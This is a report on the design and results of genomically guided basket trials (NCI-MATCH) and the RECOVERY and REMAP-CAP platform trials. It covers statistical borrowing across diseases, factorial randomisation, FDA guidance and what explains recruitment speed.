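*Molecular Landscape and Actionable Alterations in a Genomically Guided Cancer Clinical Trial* reports that the organisers also required each drug to have a recommended dose, a mutation that might predict who would respond, and at least provisional evidence that it worked in patients.

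The trial opened with ten arms, and a pilot phase showed that this was too few, since only about 8% of patients matched one. The planners had used data from less advanced cancers to estimate how common each mutation was, and some estimates were wrong by a factor of two or more. The organisers expanded the trial to 24 arms and later to 38, and the share of patients who matched an arm rose to 17.8%. About 38% had a mutation that some existing drug could target, inside or outside the trial, but the right arm might be full, not yet open or closed to their type of cancer. Only 12.4% of those screened enrolled for treatment, partly because some patients' cancers progressed while they waited.

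Nearly 6,000 patients had joined the screening by July 2017, two years ahead of schedule. The organisers then stopped requiring new biopsies and began accepting routine test results from 30 outside laboratories, which helped them find people with rare mutations. 1,201 patients had received treatment when the last arms closed in December 2022, according to ECOG-ACRIN's *Game, Set, (NCI-)MATCH* (2023).

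New arms could be slow to open, even with a shared protocol and one central ethics board for the trial. O'Dwyer and colleagues report that opening an arm sometimes took nearly a year. They blame drug supply, changes in formulation, waits for early trial results, protocol writing, staff training and reviews at individual hospitals. STAMPEDE's organisers met many of the same delays.

### How many arms succeeded

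The target for each arm was 31 analysable patients, and an arm succeeded if at least five of them responded. A drug with a true response rate of 5% would pass this test 1.8% of the time. Smaller arms were allowed a higher false-positive rate, up to 5%.

Seven of the first 27 arms to report met the goal. If every drug's response rate were only 5%, we would expect at most one or two successes, so most of the seven are probably real. ECOG-ACRIN's *Trial Results* (2026) reported an eighth success, a 75% response rate for larotrectinib in tumours with NTRK gene fusions. Still, only 79 of the 765 patients in the first 27 arms (about 10%) responded.

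These six arms show how poorly a result could carry over, even between drugs that target the same gene or pathway:

| Genetic change | Drug | Responses | Met the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRAF, V600E or V600K mutation | Dabrafenib and trametinib | 11 of 29 (38%) | Yes |
| BRAF, other mutations and fusions | Trametinib | 1 of 32 (3%) | No |
| AKT mutation | Capivasertib | 10 of 35 (29%) | Yes |
| AKT mutation | Ipatasertib | 6 of 26 (23%) | Yes |
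| PIK3CA mutation | Copanlisib | 4 of 25 (16%) | Yes |
| PIK3CA mutation | Taselisib | 0 of 61 (0%) | No |

The two AKT drugs had similar results, which makes each result more believable. But most of the responses were in breast and gynaecological cancers, and O'Dwyer and colleagues suggest that the tissue and the mutation both mattered. The two PIK3CA drugs target the same mutated gene, but only one produced responses. Their patients were not identical, however.

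Dabrafenib and trametinib block two successive steps in the MAPK pathway. The update, *Phase II Study of Dabrafenib and Trametinib in Patients With Tumors* (2026), reports 13 responses among 36 patients with 17 types of tumour. The arm contributed to an accelerated approval in June 2022 that covered tumours with the mutation and was not limited to one organ. O'Dwyer and colleagues go too far when they say the results strongly suggest that the response does not depend on the disease. The results show that the treatment works in many tissues, but the arm excluded cancers in which doctors already knew how well the combination worked, including colorectal cancer, the best-known exception.

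Most patients with a qualifying mutation also had at least one other mutation thought to cause resistance. The main successor, ComboMATCH, therefore tests combinations of drugs, and requires strong evidence from animal studies first. *Data from National Cancer Institute Combination Therapy Platform Trial with Molecular Analysis* (Meric-Bernstam, Ford and colleagues, 2023) lists other changes. Some arms take only one type of cancer, some randomise patients between treatments, and children can join the same trial as adults. Since January 2026 doctors have also been able to screen patients by testing their blood for tumour DNA, according to NCI's *ComboMATCH Clinical Trial Protocol Updates Enhance Patient Care*. Two further programmes cover blood cancers (MyeloMATCH) and immunotherapy (ImmunoMATCH).

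### Separate, pooled or borrowed

Hyman and colleagues analysed most cancers separately, while NCI-MATCH pooled all the cancers in an arm. Separate analysis keeps one disease's results from distorting another's, but with 10 or 20 patients per disease the estimates are very uncertain. Pooling estimates the average effect across patients more precisely, but that average may be wrong for every disease.

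A hierarchical model is a compromise. It assumes that each disease has its own response rate, but that these rates vary around a common average, and it pulls each disease's estimate towards that average. Statisticians call this borrowing. In a simple version, if y of the n patients with one disease respond and the average rate across all the diseases is m, the estimate for that disease is

(y + M × m) / (n + M)

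M acts like a count of imaginary patients who respond at the average rate, much as in the Bayesian updating used in I-SPY 2. Setting M to zero gives separate analyses, and as M grows without limit, the estimates approach the pooled result.

Suppose a trial enrolls ten patients in each of four diseases. The drug's true response rate is 40% in the first three and zero in the fourth, and the results happen to match exactly, with 4, 4, 4 and 0 responses. The average is 12 out of 40, or 30%. If M is 10, the estimate for the fourth disease is (0 + 3)/(10 + 10), or 15%, even though the true rate is zero.

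| Analysis | Imaginary patients (M) | Estimate for each of the first three diseases | Estimate for the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0 | 40% | 0% |
| Weak borrowing | 2 | 38% | 5% |
| Moderate borrowing | 10 | 35% | 15% |
| Strong borrowing | 40 | 32% | 24% |
| Pooled | No limit | 30% | 30% |
| Hierarchical model that learns M | Learned from the data | 33% | 20% |

In practice, statisticians usually let the data influence M, so the model borrows less when the diseases look different. The last row does this in a simplified way. It keeps the average at 30%, starts by treating the four settings from weak borrowing to pooling as equally likely, and uses the results to update their probabilities to 16%, 31%, 28% and 24%. Even with no responses in one disease, four groups of ten patients provide very little information about how much to borrow, so the model still estimates a response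 rate of about 20% for the useless treatment.

Borrowing helps when the diseases are alike. If the true rate were 40% in all four, moderate borrowing would cut the standard error of each estimate from about 15 percentage points to about 10. Separate analysis would need about 23 patients per disease to reach that precision. But if the fourth disease never responds, its estimate will centre on 15% with a standard error of only about three points, so repeating the trial would usually give much the same wrong answer.

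The vemurafenib results closely resemble this example. In the lung, thyroid, bile duct, colorectal and immune-cell cohorts that took the drug alone, 17 of 58 patients (29%) responded. With moderate borrowing, the estimated response rate for colorectal cancer would have been about 15%, far above the 4% seen in the other studies, where two of 48 patients responded.

### When results carry over

A hierarchical model of this kind assumes that, before seeing the results, nobody has a reason to expect one particular disease to respond differently from the rest. Prahallad and colleagues had published such a reason for colorectal cancer three months before the vemurafenib trial enrolled anyone. The response counts in the other cohorts contain no information about EGFR, but statisticians who knew the biology could have excluded colorectal cancer from the borrowing.

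Evidence about one category therefore supports a conclusion about another only as far as the two share a mechanism, which also matters for test results on different AI hazards. Here the mechanism included both the shared mutation and the cell's reaction to the drug. The principle can also favour combining groups. Because Erdheim–Chester disease and Langerhans'-cell histiocytosis are closely related, Hyman and colleagues' decision to put them in one cohort is easier to defend than pooling lung with colorectal cancer.

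The FDA added a section on these choices to its 2026 draft after the public asked for more advice on basket trials, as Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA revises master protocol guidance with new section on basket trials*, reports. The FDA says separate analyses may be best in many basket trials because they minimise bias. It generally does not ask companies to correct for testing one drug in several diseases. If a company wants to combine diseases or borrow between them, the agency asks it to:

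- give scientific reasons to expect similar effects, including how alike the diseases are, how the drug acts in each and whether the endpoints are comparable;
- consider whether each disease has enough patients for a separate analysis;
- choose the statistical method in advance and compare its error rates with those of the alternatives, including in cases where the drug works in only some of the diseases;
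- estimate the effect in each disease, even if the main test combines them.

A company can borrow without a formula, for example by using one disease's substudy as the main trial for that disease and offering results from related diseases as supporting evidence. How much borrowing the FDA will accept also depends on what other trials are planned. If a substudy will be the only adequate trial in a disease, the agency may expect less borrowing and more persuasive results from patients with that disease.

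## RECOVERY: new treatments and new diseases under one short protocol

RECOVERY (Randomised Evaluation of COVID-19 Therapy) is a platform trial that the University of Oxford runs in hospitals. It opened in March 2020, tested 16 treatments for COVID-19 and then moved on to influenza and bacterial pneumonia. RECOVERY's organisers added these diseases to a trial that was already running, whereas the vemurafenib trial and NCI-MATCH covered many diseases from the start. The organisers had started RECOVERY in nine days, and it is not obvious how close another trial could come to that speed without a pandemic.

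### Nine days in March 2020

The two chief investigators, Peter Horby and Martin Landray, were better prepared than the dates suggest. Horby had gained experience in Wuhan, where trials of two antiviral drugs began in January and February 2020, and had secured funding for more, according to a case study for REF, Britain's national assessment of university research. The BMJ's *RECOVERY trial* explains that Landray and his colleagues knew the Ebola outbreak had passed by the time researchers had everything in place.

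They drafted the protocol on Tuesday 10 March and submitted it for ethics approval that Friday. The ethics committee approved it on 17 March, according to the trial's public registry entry, ISRCTN's *A randomised trial of treatments to prevent death in patients hospitalised* (2020). The first patient joined on 19 March. Richard Haynes, who leads the trials unit, says in The Biomedical Scientist's *Which drugs work* that reaching this point normally takes a year or 18 months.

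The RECOVERY trial (2020) team kept the first protocol to 22 pages and designed it for doctors who might soon be overwhelmed. To enrol a patient, a doctor filled in a web form with the patient's details, the date symptoms began, the level of breathing support, other major illnesses, the date of admission and any reason to avoid one of the drugs. Staff completed a second form when the patient died or went home, or after 28 days. It covered whether the patient was alive, still in hospital, on a ventilator or on dialysis.

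The main outcome was originally death in hospital, but on 7 April the organisers changed it to death within 28 days of randomisation, which also counts people who die after going home. They could look up deaths in national records and planned to follow British patients through health records for up to ten years.

Like STAMPEDE, RECOVERY was not blinded, and the organisers conceded that this could bias reports of milder problems such as nausea. They asked hospitals to report serious reactions only if a trial drug had probably caused them. Licensed drugs came from ordinary pharmacy stock without special labels. If a patient was too ill to consent and no relative was available, a doctor who was not enrolling the patient could act as the legal representative.

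### Sixteen treatments for COVID-19

The first version of the protocol listed three treatments: dexamethasone (a steroid), lopinavir–ritonavir (an HIV drug) and inhaled interferon. Patients were twice as likely to be assigned to usual care as to any one drug, close to the ratio of √3 (about 1.7) that the square-root rule gives. Interferon never became one of the trial's comparisons. The organisers later added infliximab to the protocol but never started recruiting patients for it either.

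The recruitment dates, numbers and results in the table come from the RECOVERY trial's *Development Safety Update Report* (2026). The second column shows when each treatment first appeared in the protocol, according to its version history (RECOVERY trial, 2025).

| Treatment | Entered the protocol | Recruitment | Patients | Effect on deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dexamethasone | 13 Mar 2020 | 19 Mar – 8 Jun 2020 | 6,425 | Fewer, in patients on oxygen or a ventilator |
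| Lopinavir–ritonavir | 13 Mar 2020 | 19 Mar – 29 Jun 2020 | 5,040 | No clear effect |
| Hydroxychloroquine | 21 Mar 2020 | 25 Mar – 5 Jun 2020 | 4,716 | No clear effect |
| Azithromycin | 7 Apr 2020 | 7 Apr – 27 Nov 2020 | 7,763 | No clear effect |
| Tocilizumab | 14 Apr 2020 | 23 Apr 2020 – 20 Jan 2022 | 4,116 | Fewer, in some patients |
| Convalescent plasma | 14 May 2020 | 28 May 2020 – 15 Jan 2021 | 11,558 | No clear effect |
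| Casirivimab–imdevimab | 10 Sep 2020 | 18 Sep 2020 – 22 May 2021 | 9,785 | Fewer, in some patients |
| Aspirin | 26 Oct 2020 | 1 Nov 2020 – 21 Mar 2021 | 14,892 | No clear effect |
| Colchicine | 19 Nov 2020 | 27 Nov 2020 – 4 Mar 2021 | 11,340 | No clear effect |
| Baricitinib | 26 Jan 2021 | 2 Feb – 29 Dec 2021 | 8,156 | Fewer, in some patients |
| Dimethyl fumarate | 15 Feb 2021 | 2 Mar – 18 Nov 2021 | 713 | No clear effect |
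| Higher-dose steroids | 12 Apr 2021 | 25 May 2021 – 31 Mar 2024 | 1,749 | More, in patients not on ventilatory support |
| Empagliflozin | 5 Jul 2021 | 28 Jul 2021 – 6 Mar 2023 | 4,271 | No clear effect |
| Sotrovimab | 17 Dec 2021 | 31 Dec 2021 – 31 Mar 2024 | 1,723 | Fewer, in some patients |
| Molnupiravir | 17 Dec 2021 | 24 Jan 2022 – 24 May 2023 | 923 | No clear effect |
| Nirmatrelvir–ritonavir | 19 Jan 2022 | 28 Mar 2022 – 24 May 2023 | 137 | No clear effect |

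The rows marked "no clear effect" differ in how much they rule out, because the comparisons differed in size. The aspirin comparison included nearly 15,000 patients, enough to rule out a large benefit, while the nirmatrelvir–ritonavir comparison included 137, too few to rule out much.

Dexamethasone was the trial's most important success. The trial compared 2,104 patients who took 6 milligrams a day for up to ten days with 4,321 on usual care. The organisers announced the result 98 days after drafting the protocol, according to The BMJ's *Covid-19*. Dexamethasone reduced deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators, as *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Oncology Care and Clinical Trials* reports. It also reduced deaths among patients on oxygen, but the trial did not show a benefit for people who needed neither. UKRI's *The RECOVERY trial*, from the government agency that helped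 to fund the work, is therefore wrong to apply the one-third figure to all hospital patients.

The benefit of dexamethasone lasted at least six months. Its main harm was a small increase in other serious infections, which affected 21.4% of patients on the drug and 19.1% on usual care.

A higher dose was dangerous for some patients. In May 2022 the data monitoring committee noticed more deaths on the higher dose among patients who did not need ventilatory support, and the organisers stopped enrolling them as an urgent safety measure. The comparison stayed open for patients on ventilatory support for almost two more years. After six months, 22.0% of the patients on oxygen alone who took the higher dose had died, compared with 17.6% of similar patients on usual care.

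Hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, entered the protocol eight days after the first version. Its comparison with usual care closed 72 days after enrolling its first patient, with no sign of benefit. At six months, 33.3% of patients on the drug had died, against 30.2% on usual care (p = 0.018). This suggests harm but doesn't establish it, because a trial of 16 treatments is fairly likely to produce one such result by chance.

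### How patients could join several comparisons

In May 2020 the organisers added convalescent plasma (blood plasma from people who had recovered) using a factorial design, according to *The RECOVERY trial platform* (James Lind Library). In this design, the computer randomises each patient separately for each treatment. A patient might be assigned to azithromycin in one randomisation and to no plasma in another, and would count in both comparisons.

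With 1,200 patients and two drugs, two separate trials would each compare 300 people on a drug with 300 on usual care. Three equal arms with a shared control would give two comparisons of 400 against 400. A factorial design gives two comparisons of 600 against 600, because half of all the patients get each drug. The variance of each comparison is then half that in separate trials. In a factorial design with N patients, this variance is 4σ²/N regardless of the number of drugs, unlike in a trial with a shared control arm.

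The drugs have to be safe to take together, and the effect of one shouldn't depend much on whether the patient is taking the other. If a drug worked only in people who had not received plasma, the estimate of its effect would average over patients it helped and patients it didn't. The organisers therefore planned to check each treatment's effect with and without the others. They also gave doctors guidance on combining tocilizumab with baricitinib, since both suppress the immune system.

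The organisers kept the odds within each comparison fixed as results came in. Sirkis, Jones and Bowden (2022) re-examined this choice by simulation in *Should RECOVERY have used response adaptive randomisation?* The organisers changed the odds only when the design changed. For instance, when colchicine replaced azithromycin in November 2020, it was the only drug for adults in its randomisation, so they changed the odds from 2:1 to 1:1.

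### How hospitals could offer only some treatments

In STAMPEDE every hospital had to switch to a new protocol on the same day. RECOVERY avoided this by asking the doctor, before each randomisation, which drugs were available and suitable. If a hospital had run out of one drug, the computer chose among the rest. Doctors could also rule out a comparison if they thought a patient definitely needed the drug.

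As a result, a new arm could start with the hospitals that were ready. *Dimethyl fumarate in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* reports that only 27 British hospitals joined the dimethyl fumarate comparison, although 177 British hospital organisations were in the trial.

The statisticians compare each drug only with the "concurrently eligible" controls that the FDA prefers. They therefore leave out usual-care patients at hospitals that don't have the drug.

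### Who chose the treatments and who closed the arms

A British government advisory group on new respiratory viruses recommended the first treatments, and a World Health Organization expert group gave broadly similar advice. Under the current protocol, the trial's steering committee decides on changes, and an international committee considers new treatments for hospitals outside Europe. There must be evidence that a treatment is a suitable candidate before it is added, which is a looser condition than STAMPEDE's outside scientific review.

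The independent data monitoring committee decides how often to review the results for each arm. It has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough, and the remaining uncertainty small enough, "to affect national and global treatment strategies". If so, it tells the steering committee, which publishes the results and changes the arms.

The protocol sets no numerical threshold for this judgement, unlike STAMPEDE's hazard ratios or HEALEY's 5% futility rule. One reason is that the organisers couldn't set a realistic sample size in March 2020, when nobody knew how many patients there would be. The committee could also take account of other trials and of what doctors would find convincing. But statisticians can't calculate in advance how often a rule based on judgement will lead to a false positive.

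### Adding influenza and other pneumonia

The organisers had already added one new condition to RECOVERY in 2020, a rare inflammatory illness that some children develop after COVID-19. Influenza and bacterial pneumonia were a bigger change because neither involves the coronavirus. The organisers added three influenza comparisons to the protocol in November 2021 and one for community-acquired pneumonia (pneumonia caught outside hospital) in September 2023.

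| Part of the plan | COVID-19, March 2020 | Influenza and other pneumonia, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults in hospital with confirmed COVID-19 | Patients in hospital with pneumonia and either confirmed influenza or planned antibiotic treatment |
| Control | Usual care, without a placebo | The same |
| Assignment | One randomisation, 2:1:1:1 | A separate 1:1 randomisation for each comparison |
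| Main outcome | Death in hospital | Death within 28 days and, for influenza, time to leaving hospital alive |
| Laboratory samples | None | Nasal swabs from British influenza patients |
| Evidence needed to close an arm | Strong enough evidence on deaths | Strong enough evidence on any outcome |
| Length | 22 pages | 35 pages, plus a European appendix |

The organisers kept the web-based randomisation, 28-day follow-up, use of health records and committees. They had to rewrite the scientific rationale, entry criteria and exclusions. For example, patients who have both influenza and COVID-19 can't join the influenza steroid comparison, because doctors already know that dexamethasone helps many people with COVID-19. The patient information sheet (RECOVERY trial, 2025) now describes two types of pneumonia. The *EU Region-Specific Appendix* (RECOVERY trial, 2025) has its own version number,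 so the organisers don't have to revise it every time the core protocol changes.

Because the influenza comparisons have two main outcomes, the statisticians use Holm's procedure to keep the family-wise error rate at 5%. The smaller p-value must be below 2.5%. If it is, the larger one only has to be below 5%.

The organisers are testing the same 6-milligram dose of dexamethasone again, separately in influenza and in community-acquired pneumonia, rather than assuming that the COVID-19 results apply. The drug could plausibly work the same way in all these infections, because severe cases involve an overactive immune response and lung damage. But other trials of steroids in pneumonia have had conflicting results. In SONIA, which enrolled 2,180 adults with community-acquired pneumonia in Kenya, 22.6% of patients on steroids died within 30 days, compared with 26.0% on standard care. REMAP-CAP,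 another platform trial, stopped testing a week-long course of hydrocortisone in intensive care patients for futility. By day 90, 15.0% of patients on the drug had died, compared with 9.8% of the others.

RECOVERY has reported no results for influenza or community-acquired pneumonia. In *RECOVERY trial DMC report* (2026), Peter Sandercock, who chairs the data monitoring committee, gave the numbers enrolled by 11 May 2026: 1,361 for the antiviral baloxavir, 458 for the antiviral oseltamivir, 571 for dexamethasone in influenza and 1,930 for dexamethasone in community-acquired pneumonia.

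These groups are small for diseases with a low death rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a drug that prevents a fifth of deaths, a trial needs about 2,200 people if a quarter of patients on usual care die, and about 13,500 if 5% die. About 5% of the patients in the community-acquired pneumonia comparison had died by March 2026. Unless dexamethasone has a very large effect, this comparison will need many more patients, and funding for recruitment runs until September 2028.

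### A warning from another trial

In March 2026 the REMAP-CAP investigators told RECOVERY in confidence that they had suspended oseltamivir in critically ill adults because it seemed worse than the alternatives and possibly harmful. RECOVERY's committee met its REMAP-CAP counterparts within a week, and on 27 March Sandercock wrote that there was "no cogent reason" to suspend recruitment. In a second letter, Sandercock reported that the committee had reached the same conclusion in June, after seeing REMAP-CAP's results from 443 patients on organ support. In July RECOVERY's *Information for site staff in the UK* (2026) said that critically ill patients could still join and that a major harm would be surprising after decades of use.

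RECOVERY had little data of its own on this point. By the end of March only 57 of its 456 oseltamivir patients had been on any kind of ventilation when they joined, and 19 of the 456 had died. The decision to continue therefore relied heavily on the drug's past record and on doubts about the other trial's result. The past record is weak reassurance, because doctors can easily miss a modest increase in deaths among people who are already critically ill. Continuing is easier to defend as a way to settle the question, provided patients and doctors know about the warning.

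### Was it the design or the emergency?

The usual explanation for RECOVERY's speed is its design. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* traces the approach to ISIS-2, a heart attack trial from the 1980s. Even without a pandemic, ISIS-2 succeeded in busy hospitals by keeping the work of enrolling a patient to a minimum.

The rival explanation is that Britain gave the trial exceptional priority and had a national health service to carry it out. Public funders put in £2.1 million in March 2020. A national research network supported the trial at 177 hospital organisations, according to *Convalescent plasma in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*. In the first wave the trial enrolled more than 10,000 patients in two months, according to the University of Oxford's *RECOVERY trial*. Approval was also unusually quick. It usually takes 30 to 60 days, according to an article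 by Nicole Mather of NHS DigiTrials, a health data service, which Forge Press' *Godspeed* summarises. Mather gives nine days for RECOVERY, but that was the whole period from draft to first patient, and the ethics committee took only four days.

The later comparisons help separate the two explanations, because the design stayed much the same after the emergency ended. The table shows how long each comparison took from its first appearance in the protocol to its first patient, and how quickly it then recruited. Figures for the last two rows run to 31 March 2026.

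| Comparison | Days to first patient | Patients per day |
|---|---|---|
| Dexamethasone, COVID-19 (2020) | 6 | 79 |
| Colchicine, COVID-19 (2020–21) | 8 | 117 |
| Empagliflozin, COVID-19 (2021–23) | 23 | 7 |
| Baloxavir, influenza (from 2023) | 480 | 1.2 |
| Dexamethasone, community-acquired pneumonia (from 2024) | 117 | 2.2 |

For the first nine treatments added after the trial opened, the median wait was eight days. The figure for baloxavir somewhat exaggerates the contrast. The RECOVERY trial's *Study Protocol, Statistical Analysis Plan & DMC Charter Archive* lists the first version that included influenza as never implemented, and influenza returned to nearly normal levels in Europe only in the winter of 2022–23. The trial also needed a new funder, the American charity Flu Lab. Recruitment also depends on how many people are ill, and hospitals had far more COVID-19 patients in 2020 than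 they have influenza patients in most months. But community-acquired pneumonia is common all year round, and the pneumonia comparison still took almost four months to open and recruits about a thirty-sixth as many patients a day as dexamethasone did in 2020.

So the design can't explain most of RECOVERY's speed by itself, and the Ebola outbreaks showed that an emergency isn't enough either. Most plausibly, the emergency provided the patients, staff and rapid approvals, and the simple design let overstretched hospitals make use of them. A stronger test would compare RECOVERY with a more complicated trial that had the same priority in the same hospitals.

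Without that priority, ordinary obstacles have returned. When baloxavir ran short in December 2024, the organisers had to get approval for a new supply arrangement, even though it changed neither the protocol nor the consent forms. In November 2025, with a severe influenza season approaching, they advised hospitals to ask their regional research network for help if they lacked the staff to screen every admission.

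## REMAP-CAP: a protocol in modules, with a pandemic planned for

RECOVERY's organisers wrote one short protocol after COVID-19 had begun to spread, and revised it whenever they added a treatment. The organisers of REMAP-CAP (Randomised, Embedded, Multifactorial, Adaptive Platform trial for Community-Acquired Pneumonia) split their protocol into separate documents years before COVID-19, and always meant to use the trial in a pandemic. The trial is therefore a good test of how much researchers can settle before they know what they will face.

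The trial enrols people with pneumonia severe enough to need intensive care, 20% to 50% of whom usually die. According to *The Rise of Adaptive Platform Trials in Critical Care*, researchers conceived it after the 2009 influenza pandemic, and it has since recruited more than 13,000 patients at over 300 hospitals. Science in Public's *Which treatments will save lives in ICU?* reports that it had enrolled only 340 participants by the end of 2019, when COVID-19 appeared.

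### What is in each document

*The Randomized Embedded Multifactorial Adaptive Platform for Community-acquired Pneumonia (REMAP-CAP) study* (Angus, Berry and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial that groups treatments into domains. A domain is a set of alternatives of which a patient can receive only one, such as four antibiotic regimens, or a steroid and no steroid. Each domain has its own appendix.

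| Document | Contents | Effect of adding a domain |
|---|---|---|
| Core protocol | General entry rules, randomisation, main outcome, safety reporting, committees | Normally none |
| Domain appendix | The competing treatments, who may receive them, extra outcomes, ethical issues | The organisers write a new one and seek ethics approval |
| Regional appendix | Local management, data handling, which domains the region offers | Staff update the list of domains |
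| Statistical appendix | The full statistical model | The statisticians amend it |
| Simulations | Error rates under various assumptions | The statisticians run them again |

REMAP-CAP's *Core Protocol* (2017) names no treatments, so the organisers can replace every drug in the trial without amending it. Each region's arrangements are in a separate appendix for the same reason. A Canadian ethics committee reviews the core protocol, the domain appendices and the Canadian appendix, but does not have to read the Australian one. When the trial expanded to the United States, its organisers added the 17-page *U.S. Region-Specific Appendix* (2020).

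REMAP-CAP's designers expected to amend the core protocol infrequently, but the version history in *Core Protocol* (2019) lists five approved versions between November 2016 and July 2019.

### One patient in several domains

A computer assigns each patient one option in every domain for which the patient is eligible. At the start there were four domains:

- antibiotics, with three regimens that included a macrolide (a type of antibiotic that also dampens inflammation) and one that did not;
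- the length of the macrolide course, either three to five days or 14;
- hydrocortisone, a steroid, given for seven days, only while the patient was in shock, or not at all;
- oseltamivir for patients with influenza, given for five days, for ten, or not at all.

A patient with influenza could therefore receive any of (3 × 2 + 1) × 3 × 3 = 63 combinations. Angus and colleagues give a total of 240, which presumably includes treatments they planned to add.

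If a patient is allergic to one antibiotic, the computer assigns one of the others, provided at least two remain. Some domains apply only to patients on a ventilator. The computer also assigns other patients an option in these domains when they join, but reveals it only if they later need ventilation.

As in RECOVERY's factorial design, one person can count in several comparisons. REMAP-CAP's statisticians also want to know whether one treatment changes the effect of another, which takes far more patients. Suppose 1,200 people join two domains, one assigning a steroid or none and the other an antiviral or none, so that 300 people receive each combination. The steroid comparison has 600 people on each side and a variance of σ²(1/600 + 1/600), or σ²/300. To see whether the antiviral changes the steroid's effect, the statisticians estimate that effect separately in people who do and don't receive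 the antiviral. Each estimate compares 300 people with 300 and has a variance of σ²/150, so the difference between the two has a variance of σ²/75. That is four times the variance of the steroid comparison, so estimating the difference with the same precision would take four times as many patients, or 4,800.

In practice the overlap is also incomplete, since slightly more than half of REMAP-CAP's patients have joined only one domain.

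### How much of the pandemic plan existed before COVID-19?

The plan was less complete than the trial's reputation suggests. The 2017 core protocol contains a commitment to adapt the trial if a new respiratory infection appeared. The July 2019 version outlines a pandemic appendix that the organisers intended to add later, and lists a working group to write it. The organisers first met about the new coronavirus on 23 January 2020, and the working group approved the first version of REMAP-CAP's *Pandemic Appendix to the Core Protocol* (2020) eight days later.

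However, the appendix does not read like a response to COVID-19. It treats influenza as the most likely cause of a pandemic and discusses coronaviruses only in general terms, with SARS and MERS as examples. The working group probably already had a draft and finished it quickly.

REMAP-CAP's organisers wanted research that was "pre-planned, pre-approved, and practiced". Hospitals practised by enrolling ordinary pneumonia patients between pandemics, so they already knew the forms and procedures. The core protocol also contained an unused category for patients with a suspected or proven pandemic infection. The steering committee can open this category for the whole trial without waiting for the World Health Organization to declare a pandemic, and each hospital then switches it on when cases appear locally. The organisers expected a hospital to need less than 24 hours' notice.

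Patients in this category have their own statistical model, while other pneumonia patients stay in the original one. Under the appendix's instructions, the new model would include the steroid, macrolide and antiviral domains in an influenza pandemic, and the statisticians would start from the results of earlier patients. For any other organism, the model would include only the steroid and macrolide domains, and the statisticians would not use the earlier results.

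For other decisions the appendix gives a default and some alternatives. A committee that had seen early results could pick whichever outcome favoured a drug, so the steering committee has to choose before the first analysis of pandemic patients and publish its choices. After that it can change them only on the advice of the data monitoring committee.

| Decision | Pandemic appendix, January 2020 | What the organisers did for COVID-19 |
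|---|---|---|
| Patients | Intensive care patients, with an option to widen the entry rules | Also enrolled less severely ill hospital patients at some sites |
| Main outcome | By default, days alive and outside intensive care, up to day 21 | Days free of organ support up to day 21, with death as the worst result |
| Probability needed to declare a treatment superior | 95% by default | 99% for tocilizumab and sarilumab |
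| Existing domains | Steroids and macrolide duration | Both, with a higher steroid dose added |
| New treatments | None named | Antivirals and immune drugs first, then several other domains |

The original main outcome was death within 90 days, so with the 21-day outcome each patient's result is known more than two months sooner. Lowering the threshold would also have saved time. With a single analysis and no prior information, a useless treatment has about a 5% chance of reaching a 95% threshold and a 1% chance of reaching a 99% threshold. To have a 90% chance of detecting a given effect, a trial needs about 50% more patients at the 99% threshold than at the 95% threshold.

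The largest gap in the pandemic plan was the treatments. "Sleeping domains", which hospitals could have ready before a pandemic, were proposed, but the appendix contains none. Each new domain still needed ethics approval and contracts with hospitals.

### From activation to the first patients

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 January | Collaborators first meet about the new coronavirus |
| 31 January | The working group approves the pandemic appendix |
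| February | The trial enters pandemic mode |
| 9 March | The first patient with suspected or confirmed COVID-19 joins |
| 11 March | The organisers date the first COVID-19 antiviral appendix |
| 25 March | The first patient joins the COVID-19 immune drug domain |

REMAP-CAP enrolled its first COVID-19 patient 38 days after the appendix and opened its immune drug domain 16 days after that. RECOVERY went from a first draft to its first patient in nine days without a pandemic plan. But REMAP-CAP's first COVID-19 patient joined ten days before RECOVERY's, because the steroid domain already existed. Some of the 38 days must also have been spent waiting for critically ill patients to reach the participating hospitals.

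The new domains took longer because the organisers had to write them. REMAP-CAP's *Antiviral Therapy COVID-19 Domain-Specific Appendix* (2020) is 30 pages long and defines its main outcome by referring to the pandemic appendix. This shows how the work was meant to be divided. The appendix's writers had to justify the drugs and explain how to give them, but they didn't have to design a trial.

### Steroids: another trial answered first

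The hydrocortisone comparison included 121 hospitals in eight countries, according to *Corticosteroids for treatment of COVID-19*. The trial assigned 137 patients to a fixed seven-day course of hydrocortisone, 146 to hydrocortisone only while in shock, and 101 to no hydrocortisone. In these groups, 30%, 26% and 33% of patients died, respectively.

After RECOVERY's dexamethasone result in June 2020, REMAP-CAP's organisers stopped assigning patients to receive no steroid. At that point, the fixed course of hydrocortisone had a 93% probability of being better than none, and the other course had an 80% probability. Neither would have met even the appendix's default threshold of 95%. *REMAP-CAP rapidly identifying effective drugs for treatment of severe COVID-19*, from the trial's European sponsor, UMC Utrecht, lists corticosteroids among the treatments that improved outcomes. That overstates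 REMAP-CAP's own result, although RECOVERY's evidence supports the use of steroids.

RECOVERY's dexamethasone comparison had about 17 times as many patients as REMAP-CAP's steroid comparison. REMAP-CAP already had a steroid domain, trained hospitals and a category for pandemic patients, but this preparation couldn't make up for recruiting only in intensive care and starting with few hospitals.

### Tocilizumab and sarilumab

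The immune drug domain produced a much clearer answer. Tocilizumab and sarilumab block the receptor for interleukin-6, a protein that promotes inflammation. Patients and doctors knew which treatment each patient received. The statisticians scored each patient by the number of days, from 0 to 21, spent alive without a ventilator or other organ support, and scored death as −1. An odds ratio above 1 means patients on the drug tended to score higher.

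The main figures below come from *Antirheumatic Drugs against COVID-19 from the Perspective of Rheumatologists*, and the figures for deaths come from *Repurposing of drugs targeting the cytokine storm induced by SARS‐CoV‐2*.

| Treatment | Patients | Median days free of organ support | Deaths | Odds ratio (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tocilizumab | 353 | 10 | 98 of 350 (28%) | 1.64 (1.25–2.14) |
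| Sarilumab | 48 | 11 | 10 of 45 (22%) | 1.76 (1.17–2.91) |
| Neither | 402 | 0 | 142 of 397 (36%) | – |

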